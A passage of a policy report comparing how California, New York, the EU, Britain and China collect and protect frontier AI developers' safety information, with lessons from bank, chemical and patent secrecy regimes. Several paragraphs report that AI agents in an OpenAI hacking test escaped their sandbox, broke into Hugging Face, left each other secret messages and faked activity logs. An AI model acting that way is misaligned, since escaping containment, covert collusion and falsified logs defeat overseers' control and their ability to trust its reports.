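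The fines are also small compared with the cost of training. At $2 per chip per hour, the hypothetical run of 50,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $216 million, so a $1 million fine would add less than half a percent. The original version of New York's law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's rulemaking power could matter more than its fines. The new office may consider requiring more reports or publications, including more information after an incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that California gave its agency no comparable power. Large developers must also register with the New York office, name their main owners and share the cost of running it.

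California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Federal trade secret immunity, by contrast, covers only people who report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's amended law has no equivalent protection.

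### How California made reports on internal models confidential

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and made companies give redacted records to the public and the attorney general, who could then have requested the full versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

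Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, tried again in July 2025 with a bill based on recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as the first requirement of its kind in the country. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) collects the successive drafts. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and a safety protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final law requires neither the audits nor that level of detail.

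The change most relevant to trade secrets came on 5 September 2025. The bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, but the amended version instead required confidential summaries for the emergency office. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other such changes dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

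The case for confidentiality is stronger for internal models than for released ones. A public account of an unreleased model could show competitors how far ahead a company is and help them guess its release plans. The state still has good reason to want the information because, according to the committee's analysis, the most serious risks may appear well before a model is released.

After the change, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still called quarterly reports unnecessary, and warned that the emergency office would have to protect the reports from criminals and foreign adversaries. Villasenor raised much the same objection to federal databases, but it is weaker when applied to short summaries. The bigger problem with the summaries is that, without audits, nobody outside the company routinely checks them against the underlying tests.

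### How the law has worked in practice

Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalise what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing. These companies had published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had already decided which details to leave out. They may therefore have had little reason to use the redaction clause, and a framework published without redactions could still omit a great deal.

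The incident reporting rules had their first major test in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off some models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly. But Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

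KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Investigators' findings, which came out in late August after Snow had testified, showed that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that this was reportable deception, though it would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

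Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public cannot easily tell either, because incident reports are confidential. In 2027, the emergency office must produce its first anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

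Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The front page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

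The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those redactions were not made under SB 53, but if the state's account is accurate, officials may not be able to get an unredacted document quickly even with a subpoena.

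### Hattingh's criticism and two remedies

Hattingh's main complaint about the state bills in 2025 was that they gave officials no process for verifying or challenging redactions. A company's trade secret claim would therefore stand unless someone found another way to contest it. He also argues that even honest redactions could hide important information. In his example, a developer invents a highly efficient safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving the public unable to judge whether the test was any good.

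New York's law has since moved further from what Hattingh wanted. When he wrote, the bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request an unredacted safety document. The amended law removed that power, and California's law never included it.

Officials have some means of challenging a redaction. Both attorneys general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. The five-year retention rule preserves the evidence. In California, safety staff who report a false claim are also protected from retaliation. But officials would first need a reason to suspect a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and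 the attorney general's suspicions.

Hattingh's first remedy is the public-interest limit on trade secrecy described earlier. It would cover information about a catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company could still redact such information to protect public safety or national security. The company would make the initial judgement, and would have to disclose the secret only if it could find no other way to inform the public. Hattingh points to similar limits in existing laws, including a California provision on health and safety data and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks.

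His second remedy would require the developer to send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish the revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge companies' trade secret claims.

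Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, partly because companies would then know not to expect permanent secrecy. Official review would probably do more good in the short run, since it would deter false claims and carries less risk of a taking. Neither remedy would stop a company from leaving information out of the document. Review might even encourage vaguer documents, because a company doesn't have to redact what it never wrote down. Legislators would also need to specify what a framework must contain, as California's earlier draft did for testing procedures.

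In their letter on SB 53, the business groups had argued that requiring developers to justify redactions was less effective than exempting trade secrets and other confidential information from disclosure. An exemption would avoid the risk that a justification reveals part of the secret. But readers would not know that anything was missing, whereas even a vague note about a redaction lets an official or journalist ask about it.

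Anthropic defended SB 53 on different grounds, arguing that common disclosure requirements would stop companies from cutting back on transparency to gain a competitive advantage. That is a good reason to have a legal minimum, but a company that redacts more than its rivals can still gain an advantage if nobody checks its redactions.

Legislators mostly base their defence on what could pass. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that he did not consider the work finished. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gives this defence some support, although his published reasons did not mention the attorney general's access to unredacted records.

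New York could introduce a form of review without passing another law. Its new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and it could ask for unredacted copies, though developers might dispute whether its powers extend that far. They would also have reason to worry about confidentiality, because the RAISE Act's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but does not mention frameworks. The office would have to find another exemption in New York's public records law before it could promise to keep the full versions secret.

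## How do the European Union, Britain and China collect developers' information?

In the European Union, officials can demand the full safety document while the public gets a summary, which differs from the approach in California and New York. Britain has no law that makes developers share their models, so its testers depend on the companies' consent. China makes providers file with a regulator before they offer most generative AI services to the public, mainly so that the state can control what those services write.

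### What developers owe the EU's AI Office

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's architecture and size, the training methods and main design choices, the source and selection of the training data, and the amount of compute.

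This goes further than the American rules because it expressly includes training methods. Officials see those methods only if they ask, and the developer does not have to publish them. However, it must publish a summary of its training data, much as California's AB 2013 requires.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The hypothetical training run of 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be 16 times the EU threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce the most serious risks, protect the model and its servers, and report serious incidents.

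The Act leaves national security to the EU's member states. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that built a system solely for a defence ministry would not have to give the AI Office information about it. A model on general sale stays covered even if armies also use it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble suggests that many purely internal uses don't count as placing a model on the market. California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal models, and may therefore learn more about them than the EU does.

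### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

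Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the AI Office three kinds of document:

- **A safety framework**, which explains how the company manages severe risks. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company adopting or changing it.
- **A report on each model**, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. It describes the model's development, test results and safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
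- **Incident reports**, with deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A developer would have to tell the European Union within five days if its model weights were stolen, because that counts as a serious breach even when no one is hurt. It would generally not have to report a theft that hurt no one to California.

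Much less reaches the public. Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The hypothetical developer would have to give the AI Office its account of the hacking tests, including the finding that its monitoring missed three attacks if that affected its risk assessment. It could leave the finding out of the public summary until engineers had fixed the fault. The developer has to describe its training method only at a high level in the model report, so it could leave the two-sentence recipe out of both versions unless officials asked for it under Article 53.

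The main weakness is that companies write all these documents themselves. An open letter from three European civil society groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as compute and test results. The random examples help a little because they let an official see whether the tests resemble the company's description, but they can't show whether the company left out an embarrassing test.

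### How the EU protects what it receives

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule limits how much a thief could take in a later breach, and few of the American protections described earlier include a similar rule.

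The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds two protections. Article 339 forbids EU officials to reveal companies' confidential information even after they leave their posts, whereas it is doubtful whether the US Trade Secrets Act covers former officials. Article 340 lets a company seek damages if an EU institution unlawfully harms it. To win damages over a leak, the company would have to prove that the leak came from the institution and caused the loss.

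The protection has limits. The EU's rules on public access to documents let officials withhold commercial information unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure", an exception that FOIA's Exemption 4 doesn't have. Article 78 also includes the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, such as one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. And files can be stolen even when regulators have a legal duty to keep them secure. In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, an EU regulator, and stole documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some later appeared online.

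### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office could deal with developers only informally until 2 August 2026 but has since been able to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay these powers. The official text marks every passage the amendment changed, and neither of the two articles on collecting information has any marks.

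Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also lets the AI Office test a model, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the board of member states, and it may appoint independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API, a connection that lets testers send requests to the developer's servers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention model weights. A developer could argue that officials don't need a copy of the weights if they can test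 the model remotely, and the rule that officials may request only what is strictly necessary would support this.

The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

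The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor released models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

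By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had decided that the documents they volunteered about the summer's hacking incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. There is no public sign so far that the Commission has used Article 92 to test a model.

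Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. This exclusion is a weaker defence for a model already on sale, because it covers only the period before release. The duty to protect a model against theft and misuse also means little if it does not apply inside the laboratory.

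It is also unclear how quickly the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice came after the blog post. The EU followed up with compulsory questions about the incident, which a California official had said was below the state's reporting threshold.

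The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. EU law protects workers who report breaches of the Act, and generally allows them to reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach. An employee who reports something dangerous but legal has less protection, as is also true under the federal immunity in the United States.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

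The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's technology ministry and has tested frontier models since 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* notes that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and would need new legislation to gain that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Companies take part because the institute has skilled testers who find faults before attackers do. Microsoft signed a testing agreement in May 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The government's published memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic are not legally binding.

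Voluntary access can still be extensive. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had given the institute's testers unpublished details of its safeguards and a version of its model with fewer restrictions, so that they could look for ways around the safeguards. The institute cannot fine companies, which probably makes them more open with it than they would be with a regulator that could.

The institute protects developers' secrets partly by limiting what it publishes. It has said that it will release only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot train their models to pass its tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, which informed the public about the state of the technology without revealing which company had made each one. It has since published results for named models, and companies often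 include its findings in their system cards. It also releases Inspect, its software for running tests, for free. The software contains no information about any particular model.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to the ministry, and so to the institute. Officials can refuse to release information that a company gave them in confidence if the company could sue over the release. That exemption may not cover scores the institute produced itself, which did not come from the company. Exemption 4 of the American FOIA may likewise not cover the results of tests run by CAISI. The ministry could rely on other British exemptions for commercial interests and national security, but would then have to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure.

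### The American request of September 2026

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an official as saying that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

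The same official said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's record of testing earlier models before release, unless US agencies had always tested first and nobody had objected. The security argument has some merit, because every additional tester adds a risk of leaks. But the institute is far better funded than CAISI, so delaying its tests could leave both governments understanding the model less well.

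Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British testers could still examine models on general sale as ordinary customers, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a group of American organisations.

On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed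 about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

A British law compelling access would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer under pressure from Washington could delay its British release instead.

### Chinese filings and export registration

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

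The provider of a large model applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment. Officials can also try out the model. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample have to be acceptable. The questions cover subjects such as subversion of the state, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

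Chinese officials therefore learn a good deal about training data and censorship, but the filing is not designed to measure whether a model can break into a power grid or escape its developer's control. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses those dangers, but it is voluntary. The Measures also exclude models not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company could use a powerful model internally without filing it.

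During an inspection, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithms work. Officials and assessors must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential. That duty gives limited protection, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company would find such a demand very hard to challenge. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and their providers, but not the assessments. It had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

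In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

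Through registration, the commerce ministry would learn which technology a company plans to export. A licence could require more information, because under China's general procedure for restricted technology, an exporter submits its contract and a list of the technical documents it intends to transfer. Officials would then know the foreign customer as well as the product, although the procedure requires them to keep commercial secrets confidential.

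### Compulsion, confidentiality and publication

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they put a model on the EU market | No | Yes, for most generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| What officials receive | Documents, incident reports and answers to questions, with access to the model on demand | Use of models before and after release | Security assessments, information on training data, and use of the model |
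| Main confidentiality rule | Article 78, with limits on collection and a duty to delete | Agreements with developers, and exemptions from freedom of information law | A duty on officials to keep commercial secrets |
| What the public sees | Summaries of training data and, under the Code, of safety documents | Selected test results and research | Names of approved services |

The EU has the strongest combination of powers to demand information and rules to keep it confidential, but so far it has relied on what companies write about themselves. Britain has less power, yet its evidence is probably better because its own staff run the tests. If the AI Office began using Article 92 regularly, it would have both the power and the better evidence, though companies might then stop volunteering the unpublished details they show British testers.

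### When two governments want different things

One government can require a developer to hand over information that another government wants kept within its borders. Suppose the Commerce Department repeated its June order and barred every foreign national from using a new American model. If the AI Office then demanded access under Article 92, the developer could face an EU fine for refusing or a penalty under US export law for complying. It would probably follow the US order and withdraw the model from Europe, but the Commission might still request information about the period when the model was on sale there.

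The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by letting a company redact the model report it sends to the AI Office if national security laws that apply to the company require this. That would cover a classified result from a US government test, but it might not cover a White House request like the one in September, because a request is not a law. Article 91 contains no similar exception. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving the AI Office the results of its own tests, which are not normally classified, and leaving out only what it learned from US agencies.

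Conner notes that the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may bar developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that has seen the text may know whether it does. If that company cites the framework as a reason to refuse a European or British request, officials there may have no way to check the claim.

Chinese developers face a clearer legal barrier. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Those bodies probably include the AI Office when it enforces the Act. If the AI Office asked DeepSeek or Alibaba for training records, the company might need the Chinese government's permission to provide them. The draft export controls would affect testing less, because European evaluators could apparently still use a Chinese model through an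 API, but copying a restricted model to a secure European server could require a licence.

Incident reports are easier to share than models because they can describe what happened without including the technology. The Straits Times reports that Trump's AI task force told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents, so developers may now have to report the same hack in both Washington and Brussels. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. Such an agreement could spare companies some duplicate reports, but a secret given to one government could then reach another.

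## What do older confidential reporting systems show?

US agencies have collected companies' secrets in confidence for decades, in industries from banking to aviation. They sometimes lost control of the information, but more often they kept it secret and did too little with it.

### Bank supervision

US banks must show federal examiners almost anything they ask for, including loan files, board minutes and internal forecasts. The examiners work for the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 (closest to failure) and list problems that its managers must fix.

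Regulators call these ratings and findings "confidential supervisory information". It belongs to the agency, so even the bank may not publish it. FOIA's Exemption 8 lets the agency withhold it, and courts read that exemption broadly. A bank can also give examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to keep that advice from people who sue the bank.

Secrecy lets a bank admit a weakness to examiners without frightening its depositors into a run. Nobody can count the failures this has prevented, because the successes stay secret too. But examiners find problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the usual number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

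According to the same review, in late 2021 examiners criticised Silicon Valley Bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits, 16 months before customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. But they still rated its liquidity satisfactory, and they kept gathering evidence when they should have been making the bank fix the problems. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC admitted that its reviews of Signature had often run late, partly because it was short of examiners.

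Silicon Valley Bank's public accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, nearly as much as its equity, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The public could not see that the regulator's examiners had been complaining for more than a year and that little had changed. Publishing the complaints might have forced the managers to act, or might have started the run sooner. Keeping them secret protected the regulator from criticism as well as protecting the bank.

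### Secrecy claims for chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity, its uses, the expected volume and any safety data the company holds. Companies must also report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Pesticides come under a separate law, the one at issue in the *Monsanto* case.

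A company can mark parts of a submission as confidential business information, and officials who wrongfully disclose it face criminal penalties. But the Act generally lets EPA publish health and safety studies, except for passages that would reveal how the company makes the chemical. Toner proposes a similar division for AI between test results and the algorithms behind them.

Before 2016, a company usually did not have to justify a confidentiality claim when it made one, and most claims never expired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained confidential information. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The withdrawals show that some companies claimed secrecy they would not defend, but not that most claims were false, because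 EPA presumably chose weak claims to challenge.

A 2016 reform made companies justify most claims at the outset. EPA must now rule within 90 days on claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on at least a quarter of most other claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results up to 1 April 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
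| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |

Companies lost at least part of what they claimed in 39% of the decided cases. In an early tally reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA had fully approved 523 of 572 cases, or 91%. The higher denial rate since then may reflect stricter reviewers or a different mix of cases, and a claim can fail because the company did not justify it properly. Still, the figures are strong evidence that companies claim more secrecy than the law allows when nobody checks.

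EPA has struggled to review these claims. It listed 17,364 cases as still under review, although its other totals imply only about 7,500. Even 7,500 is roughly ten times the number that arrived in an average 90 days, the usual review period, though claims for some older chemicals had a longer deadline. The agency did not publish its final rule on making and reviewing claims until June 2023, seven years after the reform (EPA (2023)).

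Companies' warnings about chemical risks also piled up at EPA. In October 2025 the agency announced that it had cleared "an extensive backlog" of these notices, as quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications*. The companies had met their duty to warn the government, but until then the agency had not finished reviewing the notices and passing them to the right staff.

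The reform also limited many confidentiality claims to ten years unless EPA approves an extension. The first claims began to expire on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* says the agency expects the expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. With an expiry date, the company has to show that a secret still matters, so officials do not have to search for outdated claims.

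### Security at chemical plants

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security started a programme to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up the plants that held them. Companies with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to fill in an online survey. The department classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk, or 7% of the country's chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. Those sites had to assess their own weaknesses, write a plan to meet 18 security standards, and have workers checked against the terrorist watchlist.

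The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also helps run the process under Executive Order 14409, received this material. The material fell into a special protected category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only trained people who needed the information could see it, and neither federal nor state public records laws could force its release. Because one label covered all of it, officials did not have to argue over each passage, which they must do under Exemption 4.

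The best evidence that the programme worked comes from its inspections. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, wrote that CISA had been inspecting 160 sites a month and that inspectors found security gaps on more than a third of visits. Murray ran CISA's chemical security work and was urging Congress to revive the programme, but a count of gaps is fairly strong evidence that companies' plans differed from their practice. There is less evidence that the programme prevented attacks. GAO reports that by June 2026 CISA had not assessed how ending the programme had affected security.

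The programme could also miss a company that did not report to it. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. Its owners had told a state agency that they stored ammonium nitrate, but had never filed the federal survey.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator's objection blocked the bill two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA could no longer demand plans or inspect sites without an invitation. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities acquired dangerous chemicals in the next four months without federal oversight. Staff cuts in 2025 reduced the number of active employees supporting the sector from 214 to 52. When GAO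 asked for the programme's old data, CISA no longer kept them in a form that auditors could readily review.

### The breach of the chemical database

CISA kept the programme's database running after the law expired. On 19 January 2024 it ordered federal agencies to guard against flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. Four days later an intruder used Ivanti flaws to get into a device connected to CISA's chemical database. The intruder installed a hidden program there and returned to it several times over two days.

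CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder may have seen: surveys of chemical stocks, assessments of plants' weaknesses, security plans, and names submitted for terrorist vetting. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data. But the department told Congress in a notice that the agency "cannot disprove access or exfiltration", because it had limited visibility inside an "antiquated" system. The agency had encrypted the personal data but left copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although it said the intruder could not have seen them. Grassley (2025) published the notice to Congress with a letter complaining that CISA had not fully answered his questions.

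The press reported the attack in March, and CISA confirmed in June that hackers might have accessed the data, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. The database held details of 506,191 people. CISA had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the plants to notify them.

According to the notice to Congress, much of the other information in the system might already be public. If so, the special category may have covered more than it needed to. CISA was also still storing detailed security plans six months after it lost the power to enforce them, a mistake that the EU's duty to delete data officials no longer need would have addressed. CISA had a reason to keep the files, since it hoped that Congress would revive the programme, but that did not justify leaving them on an old system reachable from the internet.

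### Secrecy orders and nuclear data

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep an invention secret even if the inventor wants to publish it. The patent office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who violates an order can face up to two years in prison.

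About 50 of 600,000 patent applications a year receive a secrecy order, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Most orders cover government-backed work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a policy research group. "John Doe" orders cover private inventions in which the government has no property interest. The video *Your patent sucks* reports 18 of these in fiscal 2025, and 6,543 orders of all kinds in force.

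The number of orders in force keeps growing because officials rarely lift one. It stood at 5,680 at the end of fiscal 2016. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that over the next year agencies imposed 132 new orders and lifted 28, or about one in 200 of those already in force.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it. The definition makes no exception for private research. The Act also requires anyone who invents something useful for producing or using nuclear material to describe it to the government, generally within 180 days of recognising its use, unless they describe it in a patent application.

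Both laws provide for compensation. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, an inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention, but only once the patent office has found that the application would otherwise succeed. The agency can settle the claim. If the agency and the inventor can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Courts want proof of actual loss, which is hard to provide when the inventor could not show the product to buyers. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, but lets inventors apply for an award.

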